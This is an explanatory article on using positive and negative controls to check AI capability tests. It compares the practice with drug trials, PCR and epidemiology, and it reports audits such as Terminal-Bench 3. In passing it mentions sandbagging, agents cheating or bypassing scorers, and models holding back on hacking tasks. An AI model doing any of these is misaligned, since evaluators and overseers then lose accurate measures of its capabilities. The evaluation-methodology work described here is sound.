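# Positive and negative controls in AI capability testing

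## What a control is, and which parts of an AI test it checks

In experimental science, a control is a run whose correct result the experimenter knows in advance. It checks whether the measuring apparatus works. For example, a laboratory that screens blood for a virus also tests one sample known to contain the virus, which should come back positive, and one known to be free of it, which should come back negative. If either result is wrong, something in the procedure has failed, and the staff do not rely on that day's other results until they know what.

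The equivalent in AI research is the capability test, a set of tasks given to an AI system to find out what it can do. Developers and governments use these tests to judge, among other things, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. In those cases they hope for a null result, meaning that the capability did not appear. A broken test also produces null results, and testers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed.

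A model that attempts forty hacking tasks and passes none may be unable to hack, but six other causes could produce the same result. A missing file may make the tasks unsolvable, or the tool through which the model types commands may be broken. The scorer (the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt passes) may reject correct answers. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, underperform deliberately (which researchers call sandbagging), or use up its allowance of text or time before it reaches the answer.

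The six explanations for failure other than inability all occur in practice. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected documented cases from the records of several testing organisations. They also re-examined the fifty tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, and found errors or ambiguities in 25. The average rate at which thirteen models could pass a task five times out of five was 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks, compared with 20.8% on all fifty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* offers the rule of thumb that, for frontier models, zero passes over many attempts is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". That is sensible advice for a company testing its own products, but it is much less useful in a test of dangerous capability, where the tasks may well be too hard for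 the model.

### The parts of a capability test

Many of these tests are now agentic, meaning the model works through many steps with tools instead of answering one question. The harness is the software that runs the task and supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and budget. Harbor is a framework for running such tests, and *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, part of its documentation, lists the files that make up a task: an instruction, a definition of the environment, a script that tests the result, and the task author's own solution. A single run has six steps, any of which can fail.

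1. The harness gives the model the instruction. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes that included a set of 79 hacking puzzles. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", and this slip caused four of ten attempts to fail.

2. The harness sets up the environment, usually an isolated virtual computer with the files and services that the task needs. In the same exercise two agents attempted another puzzle ten times each and failed all twenty times. The record showed an agent trying to fetch a file from the internet and getting a network error. The investigators then opened the same file in an ordinary web browser without trouble.

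3. The model works, calling tools and reading what comes back. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages, and another on which refusals had lowered the estimate of what models could do. Budget matters at this step as well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a rise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at the top of that range.

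4. The run ends and leaves a final state. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. Work can also end up where nobody looks for it: Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without naming a location, while the tests expected it at one particular path.

5. The scorer inspects the final state. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, a rigid scorer penalised the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991… Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% there. After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

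6. The harness records the score. In Harbor the test script writes a 1 or a 0 to a small file. Even this can go wrong. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI models acting as scorers, includes a case in which the judging model correctly reasoned that the required file did not exist, and the recorded verdict was a pass.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that testers first identify where each failure arose (the task and environment, the record of the run, the scorer, or the agent) and only then ask what the agent did wrong. This is good practice but laborious, and shortcuts give rough answers. For example, Seah and colleagues searched their records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of an infrastructure fault in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. They add that the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes,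 so it is unclear how many of those failures the faults caused. With a control, testers don't have to trace failures this way because they know in advance what the result should be.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a run that should pass if the test setup works, and a negative control is a run that should fail. If a positive control fails, the testers have found a false fail, where an attempt that deserved credit didn't get it. If a negative control passes, they have found a false pass, where an attempt got credit without doing the task.

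AI testers use "positive control" and "negative control" for both tasks and test-takers. A control task has a right result that is known in advance and is the same for anyone who honestly attempts it. A test-taker is whatever attempts the task, whether a model in its harness, a person, a stored solution, or a program that does nothing. A control test-taker has a right result known in advance on a given task, which can be one of the test's real tasks. Either a task or a test-taker can be a positive or a negative control, so there are four kinds.

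| | Control task | Control test-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Open notes.txt and submit the word in it." Any model with working tools should pass. | The task author's own solution, which a program runs in the model's place. The scorer should accept it. |
| Negative | A puzzle that asks for a secret string which the testers never put on the machine. No honest attempt can pass. | A program that submits an empty attempt. The scorer should reject it. |

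The columns check different parts of the apparatus, so one can't replace another. Harbor's "Oracle" agent copies the author's solution into the environment and runs it there. A pass shows that the real task is solvable and that the scorer accepts at least one right answer. But no model reads the instruction or calls a tool, so this control would miss a garbled prompt or a broken command line. The notes.txt task takes the model through all six steps, so it can catch those faults, but it uses an easy substitute and wouldn't reveal that a file is missing from the real task.

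Negative controls are necessary because a fault in scoring can exist even if no model has used it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined a collection of agent tasks called AutoLab and found 24 that had a shortcut to a score. Several agents had solved such tasks by doing the work, so their records alone would have made the scoring look sound. An empty submission would not reveal every shortcut either, since many require the test-taker to do something.

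### Reading a score alongside its controls

Once the controls have run, the score on the real tasks has a different meaning in each of four situations.

| Positive control | Negative control | A pass on the real tasks | A zero on the real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails, as it should | Evidence of the capability | Evidence against the capability, at that difficulty and budget |
| Passes | Passes | Doubtful, as it may be a false pass | Still evidence against, since even a lax scorer gave no credit |
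| Fails | Fails, as it should | Probably genuine, but the total score may be too low | Almost no information |
| Fails | Passes | Almost no information | Almost no information |

The two middle rows show that belief in a pass depends mainly on the negative control, while belief in a zero depends mainly on the positive one. A tester who wants to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore benefits most from positive controls. These establish what clinical researchers call assay sensitivity, a particular study's ability to detect an effect if there is one.

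In an example with invented numbers, the testers run the author's solution on all forty hacking tasks, submit an empty attempt to each, and give the model ten easy tasks like the notes.txt one.

Suppose a model scores 0 out of 40. If the solutions pass all 40 tasks, the empty attempts pass none, and the model passes all 10 easy tasks, the zero is worth taking seriously. If the solutions pass only 28 tasks, the testers have no evidence that the other 12 can be passed, and the result to report is 0 out of 28 until someone repairs them. If all 40 solutions pass but the model passes only one of the 10 easy tasks, the environment and scorer look sound, so the testers check the instruction, the tools and the model's willingness to act before interpreting the zero. Now suppose the model scores 6 out of 40 instead, and the empty attempt passes four of those six tasks and no others. Excluding those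 four leaves two passes out of 36 as evidence of skill.

Even the first of these cases doesn't rule out some of the seven explanations. A model that copies a word out of a text file may still refuse to write an attack program, or hold back when it detects that the subject is hacking. Ten short tasks are also weak evidence about whether the budget was large enough for forty long ones.

*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of catching failures by AI agents, reports a real case of the third or fourth row in the table. Its first scoring program built the list of candidate answers from the wrong data and dropped the true answer from the group where it belonged, so every method scored zero. All six of the benchmark's controls also failed, which showed that something was wrong, and a run with a known correct value then exposed the bug. Without the controls, the zeros could easily have been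 mistaken for a sign that the problem was hard.

False passes can distort a result just as badly. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

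### Other meanings of the word

In statistics, "control" most often means a control group, which is different from the positive and negative controls discussed here. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary study of caffeine and blood pressure. The control group drinks decaffeinated coffee, and the researchers compare the caffeine drinkers with this group without knowing beforehand what its blood pressure will do. A person who sits quietly and drinks nothing is a negative control, because their blood pressure should not change, and a person who takes a drug known to raise blood pressure is a positive control. Hunter and colleagues found scientists using "negative control" for an untreated group, for a group on standard care, and for a separate population that should show no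 response. They prefer the terms "null" and "non-null". Masca, Hensor and colleagues (2015), in *RIPOSTE*, a guide to designing laboratory studies, draw a similar line between comparison groups, whose data help to answer the research question, and "analytical controls", which check that the laboratory's processes are running as expected.

A control variable is a condition that researchers hold constant or adjust for, such as the token budget when they compare two models. A baseline is a score to compare against, such as that of last year's model or a human expert. The older model is a control test-taker only if the testers already know what it should score. "AI control" is the name of an unrelated research field about using monitoring and restrictions to prevent harm from models that may be working against their operators.

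### METR's spurious and real bottlenecks

An early form of the idea appears in METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. METR asked testers to sort failures by cause. Spurious bottlenecks are unrelated to underlying ability, and a bug fix or a little extra training removes them across nearly all tasks. METR's examples include ethical refusals and a harness that cuts off the end of the instructions. Real bottlenecks have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A third class, "tradeoffs", covers failures whose remedy helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

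A failure's class determines how it affects the score. For every spurious failure, testers should fix the problem and rerun the task, patch over the problem and continue, or count the run as a success. They should try in good faith to overcome real bottlenecks on a set of practice tasks, then count any that remain on the actual test as failures.

Like a control, this sorting aims to keep faults of the apparatus out of the verdict on the model, but it happens after the failure and relies on judgement. METR's lists count a model that gives up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, and one that abandons a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff. Two careful readers of the same record could disagree about which of these it shows. METR called the recommendations informed guesses and said it had not confirmed by experiment that the classes were natural ones.

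The guidelines also proposed running the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and checking that the score matched expectations, which is closer to a true control. METR had not yet decided what score to expect and planned to add one after a full trial, so until then the reference model could serve as a rough check at best.

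## When a null result counts: lessons from clinical trials and laboratories

Drug regulators dealt with ambiguous null results long before AI testers did. When patients on a new drug improve no more than patients on a placebo (a dummy pill that looks the same), either the drug does not work or the trial could not have detected its effect. The main guidance on this problem is *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), which the ICH, an international conference, drew up for the regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States. It defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to "distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment".

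### Why finding nothing proves less than finding something

A trial that finds a real difference between two treatments also shows that it could detect one. If patients on the new drug do clearly better than those on placebo, then the dose was high enough, enough people took their pills, and the rating scale registered the change. A trial that finds no difference usually doesn't show that it could have detected one.

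How much a trial's insensitivity matters depends on what the researchers hope to conclude. Most trials are designed to show that a new drug beats placebo, and an insensitive trial could miss the drug's effect, so the company has good reason to run it well. A non-inferiority trial compares the new drug with an established one and is designed to show that it is not worse by more than a chosen margin. Insensitivity helps the company here, because two drugs that both did nothing would look equally good. Skipped doses, misdiagnosed patients and careless ratings shrink the gap between the groups, and ICH warns that sponsors of these trials have less incentive to prevent them. Some incentive remains, since poor measurement also widens the statistical uncertainty and makes it harder to rule out a difference as large as the margin. A developer that hopes its model will score zero on hacking tasks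 lacks even this incentive, because a broken tool makes a zero more likely.

The closest clinical parallel to a test for dangerous capability is a trial meant to show that a drug lacks a particular side effect. Equal rates of the side effect on drug and placebo mean little if the investigators would have missed it. ICH's usual remedy is to add a group of patients who take a drug that does cause it. Patients seldom volunteer sexual side effects, for example, so a trial that waited for complaints would undercount them. The FDA (2015), the American drug regulator, required two successful trials from companies that wanted to label an antidepressant as free of these effects. Each trial had to include a drug that demonstrably caused sexual dysfunction among that trial's own patients.

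### The three-arm trial

A three-arm trial gives one group a new drug, another a drug with a good record, and a third a placebo. In this invented example, researchers run two such trials of a new antidepressant, with 150 patients in each group. After eight weeks, they record how far each group's average score on a depression scale has fallen. Patients vary so much that a gap of less than about 1.8 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

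| Average fall in depression score | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| New drug | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Known drug | 12.0 | 9.3 |

The known-drug row is needed to tell the two trials apart, because the placebo and new-drug rows alone lead to the same conclusion in both. In Trial A, the known drug beat placebo by 3.0 points, so the trial could detect a benefit of about that size, and the new drug didn't have one. In Trial B, the known drug beat placebo by only 0.3 points, so the trial failed to detect the benefit of a drug that works and may also have missed a benefit from the new one. In the FDA's terms, Trial A is "negative" and Trial B is "failed".

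Trial B would be even more misleading without its placebo group. The new drug scored 9.4 and the established drug 9.3. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the new drug could be at most about 1.7 points worse. With a margin of 2 points, the researchers could declare it non-inferior, although neither drug had a measurable effect.

A positive control can fail even in a faultless trial. If the known drug's true benefit were 2.5 points, a trial of this size would still miss it nearly one time in four.

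### How often effective antidepressants fail

Results like Trial B's are common in depression research. *Exploratory Analyses of Efficacy Data From Major Depressive Disorder Trials* (Khin, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examined 81 placebo-controlled trials that companies had submitted to the FDA between 1983 and 2008. It included only drugs and doses that specialists widely regarded as effective, but the drug beat placebo in just 53% of the trials. Newer drugs did no better. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) counted 15 successes in 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

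The benefit is small compared with everything else that affects the score. In the trials Khin and colleagues studied, drugs outperformed placebo by about 2.5 points on average, while the improvement on placebo alone ranged from 3.7 to 12.4 points across the American trials. Khin and colleagues could not fully explain the failures, though trials whose patients began with more severe depression tended to do better. With a failure rate this high, one null result should lower confidence in a drug only modestly. Someone who gave a new antidepressant an even chance of working should still give it about one chance in three after a single null result from a trial that had no group taking a known drug.

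All of this assumes that the known drug works. Ioannidis questioned that assumption in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (2008), pointing out that journals had reported almost all published trials as successes, when only about half of all trials had succeeded. If both drugs were useless, Trial B's result would be accurate. Turner and colleagues still found a small benefit using the regulator's files, which include the unpublished trials. The doubt is still fair, because the value of a positive control depends on how strong the evidence is that it should pass.

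The antidepressant gepirone shows how much the interpretation of a null result can depend on the control. It was tested in twelve short trials. It beat placebo in two, and the company and the regulator agreed to disregard three others as uninformative. The remaining seven found no benefit. Four of those seven had included a known drug, which also failed to beat placebo on the measures the researchers had chosen in advance, so all four counted as failed trials under the FDA's definition.

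FDA reviewers then reanalysed the four trials using a different version of the depression scale. The known drug now beat placebo in two of them and gepirone in three, and the reviewers reclassified those three as negative. Kong (2007), in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, had earlier cited a similar pattern to dispute the company's claim that its trials lacked assay sensitivity. The argument has some force, because a trial that finds a real difference between two treatments must be able to detect one. But the reviewers found the difference only after changing the measure, and their colleagues disputed whether it counted. Another FDA reviewer asked why failed trials should be left out of the count at all, and noted that three of gepirone's negative trials had no known-drug group, so they could not have been excused as failed. epocrates' *When two positive trials outweigh a dozen negatives*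 (2026) reports that the FDA's outside advisers voted in 2015 that the company had not established gepirone's efficacy, but that senior officials approved it anyway.

### When no positive control can run alongside

Doctors can't give placebo to patients with a deadly infection when a cure exists. Trials of new treatments for such illnesses therefore have only two groups, one given the new drug and one given the known drug, and nothing in the trial shows that the known drug worked this time. ICH allows researchers to infer assay sensitivity, the trial's ability to distinguish an effective drug from a less effective or ineffective one, from two other kinds of evidence.

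Researchers must first show historical evidence of sensitivity, meaning that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones. This is easy for many infections, because far more patients recover with treatment than without it. It is very hard for depression, and ICH puts anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies in the same group. The standard drugs for these conditions work, but nobody can specify a trial that would reliably show it.

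The researchers must then show that they ran the new trial properly and in the same way as the old ones. They check, for instance, whether patients had the disease and took the drug, whether other medicines interfered, and whether so many patients recovered on their own that the drug could not improve the outcome. They can finish these checks only after the trial ends.

This substitute is weaker because its evidence comes from other trials. It assumes that the known drug has about the same effect now as it had in those trials. A 2025 draft from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, calls this assumption constancy. Diagnosis and routine care change over the years, so the drug's effect can shrink even if the new trial has no faults. A review of how the trial was conducted also finds only the faults that somebody thought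 to look for. Sometimes the only warning is an odd result for the known drug, such as an antibiotic cure rate far above or below its usual level. Where trials of a disease often fail, EMA advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group.

### Controls inside the sample

Laboratory scientists, unlike trial designers, can put the positive control into the same tube as the sample. The clearest example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard test for many viruses, which detects a chosen stretch of genetic material by copying it until there is enough to see. A technician extracts DNA from the patient's sample and mixes it with a copying enzyme and primers, short strands that match the two ends of the target. A machine heats the tube to separate the DNA strands, then cools it so that the primers attach and the enzyme can build new copies. Each cycle can at most double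 the target, so thirty cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. A fluorescent probe glows as the copies accumulate, and a tube that stays dark to the end counts as negative.

Laboratories usually run two control tubes through the machine with the patients' samples. One holds a known amount of the target (the positive template) and should glow. If it stays dark, the enzyme, the primers or the machine has failed. The other, the no-template control, holds water in place of DNA and should stay dark. A glow there suggests that stray DNA has contaminated the ingredients.

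Both control tubes can give the expected results while a patient's result is wrong. Blood contains substances that block the copying enzyme, and traces of them can survive the extraction. The control tubes contain no blood, so the enzyme isn't blocked there. Laboratories therefore add an internal control, a second and harmless DNA sequence, to every patient's tube, with its own primers and a probe of another colour. The laboratory can report a negative only if the internal control glows and the target doesn't. If neither glows, something has inhibited the reaction and the result is invalid, so the technician dilutes or purifies the sample and tries again. If only the target glows, laboratories commonly accept the positive, because the glow itself shows that the reaction worked, and a large amount of virus can use up the ingredients before the internal control is copied.

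The internal control checks only the steps after the technician adds it. If added just before the copying starts, it can't detect that the extraction lost the virus, and even if added to the raw sample, it can't detect that the swab missed the patient's throat. Some tests therefore look for a human gene, which should be present whenever the swab has picked up any cells.

Chemists use a similar method, called spike-and-recovery, when they measure how much of a substance a sample contains. They divide the real sample in two, add a known amount of the substance to one half, and measure both. The recovery is the increase in the reading divided by the amount added. Suppose a soil extract reads 0 for a pesticide, then reads 3 after the chemist adds 10 units. The recovery is 30%, so something in the soil is keeping the test from detecting most of the pesticide, and the original zero is unreliable.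 If the second reading were 9.6, the recovery would be 96% and the zero would be much more believable. Many laboratories accept recoveries from about 80% to 120%.

The method's strength is that it exposes the added substance to whatever else the sample contains, which a control in clean water does not. It can still overstate how well the test works, because pesticide that has spent years bound to soil particles may be harder to extract than pesticide the chemist added that morning.

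### Negative-control outcomes in epidemiology

Epidemiologists often can't assign treatments, so they compare people who happened to receive one with people who didn't. In 2010 Marc Lipsitch and colleagues proposed that epidemiologists use negative controls, as laboratories do. In one of their examples, old people who had a flu vaccine were much less likely to die or to enter hospital with pneumonia. The original investigators then ran the same analysis on hospital stays for injuries, and the vaccine seemed to protect people from those too. Since a flu vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, some of its apparent benefit probably came from healthier people being more willing to get vaccinated.

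Injury served here as a negative-control outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives the two conditions that Lipsitch and colleagues set for such an outcome. The treatment must not cause or prevent it, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Nobody can verify that the biases are the same, and researchers seldom argue that they are. In a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% gave a reason for believing that the biases were the same.

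A clean result on a negative control is therefore limited reassurance. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Bots and colleagues add that negative controls are sometimes poor at catching errors that pull a result towards zero, such as putting patients in the wrong category, and that positive controls may work better there. They describe making a positive control by taking an outcome that the treatment doesn't affect, adding artificial cases until treated people have, say, twice the risk, and checking whether the analysis reports a doubling. This is close to a chemist's spike and has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the artificial cases suffer the same measurement errors as the real ones.

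### What carries over to AI tests

AI testers need to check the environment and scorer of every task, whereas laboratories can run a few controls per batch. A chemist can divide one jar of soil in two, and random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike on average, but each task in a set of forty hacking tasks is a separate piece of software with its own files and its own way of checking the answer. A known solution can pass one task while another task is missing a file. AI testers do have one advantage over doctors, who can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. Testers can copy a task's virtual computer and give one copy to the model and another to a control test-taker, although they can't copy a live website that the task depends on.

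A control task may also require different skills from the real task. The positive tube in PCR uses the same primers and enzyme as the patient's tube, and the known drug in a trial treats the same illness as the new one. Copying a word out of notes.txt has much less in common with breaking into a server. Following the epidemiologists' rule, testers should name the fault that each control is meant to expose before the test and explain why that fault would also affect the real task.

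The internal control adapts well to AI testing. The investigators in Seah and colleagues' study used a browser to open the file that an agent couldn't fetch, which was in effect a clean control tube, with nothing to block the reaction. An internal control would have the agent itself fetch a small file from the same address at the start of every attempt. If the fetch failed, the testers would record the attempt as invalid and run it again. This extra step should be short because it uses some of the budget and could change how the model approaches the task.

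Spike-and-recovery also has a plausible equivalent. Testers could give the model the part of the solution they think it lacks, such as the location of the security flaw, and leave it to do the rest in the real environment. If it succeeds, the tools, budget and scorer all allow for success on that task, and the model's earlier failure probably lay in finding the flaw. The caution about soil applies here too, because a model that finds the flaw unaided will have spent much of its budget by then and may run out before it can exploit the flaw.

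Negative-control outcomes help most when testers compare two scores. Suppose a developer retrains a model to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology, and its score on biology questions falls from 60% to 20%. If its score on history questions in the same format also falls, from 60% to 25%, the retraining has probably damaged the model generally or made it refuse questions of all kinds. Testers who saw only the biology score would have thought the retraining had worked.

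The analogy is weakest when the test-taker can recognise a control. A piece of DNA reacts the same way whether or not the tube is a control, but a model may treat an obvious toy task differently from a realistic attack. Drug trials have a milder form of this problem. Researchers make the placebo look identical to the drug, but ICH notes that patients can still guess which they have from the drug's effects. AI testers can make their controls resemble the real tasks, and some practise on models in which a hidden capability has been planted.

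AI testers often rely on historical evidence without calling it that. If last year's model performed well at hacking in a particular harness, they may assume that the harness will work as well for this year's model. This is the constancy assumption, and it can fail if the new model requires a different tool-call format or more text for its reasoning. Rerunning last year's model on the same tasks in the same week would at least show that the set-up still works for one capable model.

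The dispute over gepirone shows the risk of waiting until the results are in to decide what a control has shown. A drug company benefits from dismissing an unwelcome null result as a failed trial, whereas an AI developer usually benefits when a doubtful null result stands, so it is tempted to accept a control that only partly worked. Testers can guard against both problems by writing down, before the first run, what each control must score and which results they will discard if it falls short.

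## Positive controls: tasks that a working set-up must pass

Ranking positive controls by how much of the set-up they test helps testers choose among them. If a control that tests only a small part fails, the fault is easy to locate because there are few places to look. A control that tests nearly everything is more likely to reveal a fault, but testers then have to find where it is.

| Positive control | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
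|---|---|---|
| Write a file and read it back | A dead command line, or a model that won't act at all | Every other tool, and everything about the real tasks |
| A short task that needs every tool | A missing or misconfigured tool | Faults in the real tasks, and faults that appear only in long runs |
| Reference-solution run (the author's own solution) | A task that nobody can solve, or a scorer that rejects the author's answer | The instruction, the model's tools, and other right answers |
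| A person or a stronger model in the same harness | A misleading instruction, or a scorer that accepts only the author's route | Faults that affect only the model under test |
| Reproducing a published score | Large faults anywhere, including in how the testers run the model | Faults in single tasks, and faults that the original test shared |

The reference-solution run does not fit neatly into this order. It tests the real environment and scorer, which the two easier controls do not use, but it does not involve the model.

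### Trivial tool calls and short tasks

Even a trivial control needs careful design. If the testers ask a model to write "heron" to a file, read the file and submit its contents, the model can submit "heron" from memory whether or not either step worked. Testers can avoid this by putting a random string in one file and asking the model to copy it into another. The scorer then opens the second file from outside the model's session, because some tools report success without having done anything. The whole control takes seconds, so the harness can run it at the start of every attempt.

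The next level of control should use each tool in a way that shows which one failed. Suppose the real tasks give the model a command line, a web browser and an image viewer. The testers could split a six-character code, putting the first two characters in a text file, the next two on a local web page and the last two in large print in a picture. If the model submits the first four characters and reports that it can't see the rest, the fault is probably in the image viewer.

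A positive control that required reading an image would have revealed a fault that Harbor's developers found only later, when they built Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks selected from 54 existing benchmarks. They ran each model in both a commercial coding tool, such as Claude Code, and Terminus-2, a plain text terminal that can't display images. On tasks that required reading a figure, a game board or a photograph, there were 12 cases where a model succeeded only in the commercial tool and 1 where it succeeded only in Terminus-2. On all other tasks, the counts were 37 and 39.

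### Why a reference solution can't certify the model's tools

The author's solution would have passed those image tasks in either harness, because the computer runs it directly as a script. *Agents and Solvers*, Meridian Labs' documentation for a program that runs Harbor tasks, describes this as running the solution "instead of using a model".

A reference-solution run skips the steps that a model's commands go through. In a model run, the harness sends the instruction and the list of tools to the server that runs the model. The model replies with text, and the harness has to find a tool call in that text, check its format and run it. The harness then trims the output to a manageable length and sends it back to the model for the next step. If the harness discarded every command that the model issued, the reference solution would still pass every task.

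The format check alone can cause failures. Terminus-2 requires models to write each action in JSON, a strict text format in which one misplaced quotation mark makes the whole message unreadable. Harbor's developers found at least one rejected message in 7.3% of the runs by open-weight models (those whose developers publish the model itself), and as many as four in a single run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus almost never made this mistake. The same tool interface can work well for one model and badly for another, so testers need to repeat the easy controls for each model.

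Testers can close part of the gap by rewriting the author's solution as a series of tool calls in the model's own format and feeding them through the harness. This would show that the harness can read and run correct calls, but not that the model can write them.

A reference solution can also pass when the instruction is wrong or incomplete, because the same person usually wrote the solution and the scorer, and both may rely on something the instruction never mentions. Harbor's reviewers rejected material from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, because the tests checked for particular labels and log messages that the instruction hadn't specified. An author who knows about the labels will include them without thinking. Anthropic describes a similar problem in METR's time-horizon tasks, some of which asked the model to reach a stated score when the scorer required it to exceed that score.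 Models that followed the instruction failed, while those that ignored it and kept optimising did better. A reference solution that exceeded the stated score would have passed without revealing the mismatch.

### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

The largest published use of reference solutions to interpret zero scores comes from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks that outside contributors write and reviewers vet. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) audited a frozen copy of its records, covering 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* Agents made ordinary attempts in 21,219 of the runs, and in another 4,668 they were prompted to pass by any route they could find. The rest were controls, with 1,605 runs of the reference solution and 1,309 do-nothing runs, which submit an empty attempt.

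On 125 of the tasks, no ordinary attempt had passed. The researchers checked a list of conditions in order and gave each task the first label that applied.

| Order | Condition | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author's solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| 3 | Evidence other than the score shows that an attempt defeated the scorer | Passable only by bypassing the scorer | 4 |
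| 4 | At least one reference-solution run is on record, and all of them passed | Certified unsolved | 78 |
| 5 | None of the above | Uncertified | 21 |

Because each task gets only one label, a task with both a broken solution and an unreliable network counts only as broken. Infrastructure was therefore the first problem found on eight tasks, but it may have affected more. The researchers counted a bypass only if a file or change that defeated the check was still in place at scoring, so an agent that tampered with something and then put it back didn't count.

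Agents never passed two of the tasks, but for different reasons. They attempted "iron-codex" 33 times. The author's solution passed, infrastructure faults were not the main cause of failure, and half of the failed attempts produced more than about 275,000 tokens of output, so the agents had evidently worked at the problem. The researchers certified the task as unsolved. Agents also failed "pipeline-tied-weights" on all 18 attempts, but each attempt ended in an infrastructure fault before the agent had done any substantial work, so these failures provide no information about what the agents can do.

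The number of certified tasks depends heavily on how much evidence one requires. Of the 125 tasks, 85 have a reference solution that passed at least once. Removing those with mostly infrastructure failures leaves 79, and removing the one with a proven bypass leaves 78. Requiring two reference-solution runs as well leaves only 25. The other 53 were excluded because the records contain only one run of each solution. A second run matters because a solution may depend on timing, a random number or a remote server, and one that works half the time has an even chance of passing a single run. Repeating the same solution still tests only one route to the answer, so Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also recommend solutions written independently by someone else.

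The 21 uncertified tasks also lack evidence, and may have nothing wrong with them. All 85 tasks with a passing reference solution fall under other labels, and none of the 21 has a solution known to fail. Running the reference solutions could probably settle most of them, but Harbor's task format makes a solution optional, and a task without one can't be checked this way.

If we count only the first three labels, 26 of the 125 zeros, about one in five, had an identified fault. Harbor's reviewers, who read the tasks and the agents' records, rejected roughly a third of their hardest candidates as broken. The figures come from different collections and methods, but both are far too high for anyone to assume without checking that an unsolved task is hard.

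Testers also can't identify broken tasks by looking for unusually low pass rates. The audit covered 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark. Agents passed 17% of attempts on tasks that reviewers had rejected as ambiguous, 18% on those with a broken or unpredictable set-up, and 10% on those rejected as too hard or as having a scorer that fitted one particular solution too closely. These rates are close together, and a valid but difficult task could easily produce any of them.

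Certification shows that the author's solution worked and that the obvious faults were absent, but the agents may still have spent their time installing software and never reached the part that was meant to be difficult. To check for this, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a "hint ladder", in which testers hold everything else fixed and give the model a little more of the answer at each step. This applies the chemist's spike-and-recovery method to a task. They haven't yet run it, and Harbor's developers have put off a similar experiment because of the cost.

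### Stronger test-takers and the CORE-Bench scores

A person who attempts the task in the same environment, with only the written instruction, can reveal assumptions that are hard to see in the task author's own solution. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt passed, and should be able to pass the task themselves. However, human testers are expensive, and they type commands directly, so this control doesn't test the model's tool-call format. Running a stronger model does test that format, but there may be no stronger model available when testing the most capable ones.

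CORE-Bench shows that a capable agent can uncover scoring errors that a careful positive control misses. Its tasks give an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and ask it to install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's creators ran every task by hand three times, a careful positive control, and used the spread of the results to decide which answers to accept. On some tasks all three runs gave exactly the same number, so the accepted range shrank to almost nothing and the scorer marked tiny rounding differences as errors. The creators' own answers passed because the range had come from them. The best agents at the time scored only about 20%, so few attempts got far enough to reveal the problem.

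CORE-Bench's creators published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, their standard harness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The creators checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025). The model scored 78% in Claude Code before any change to the scoring.

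| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

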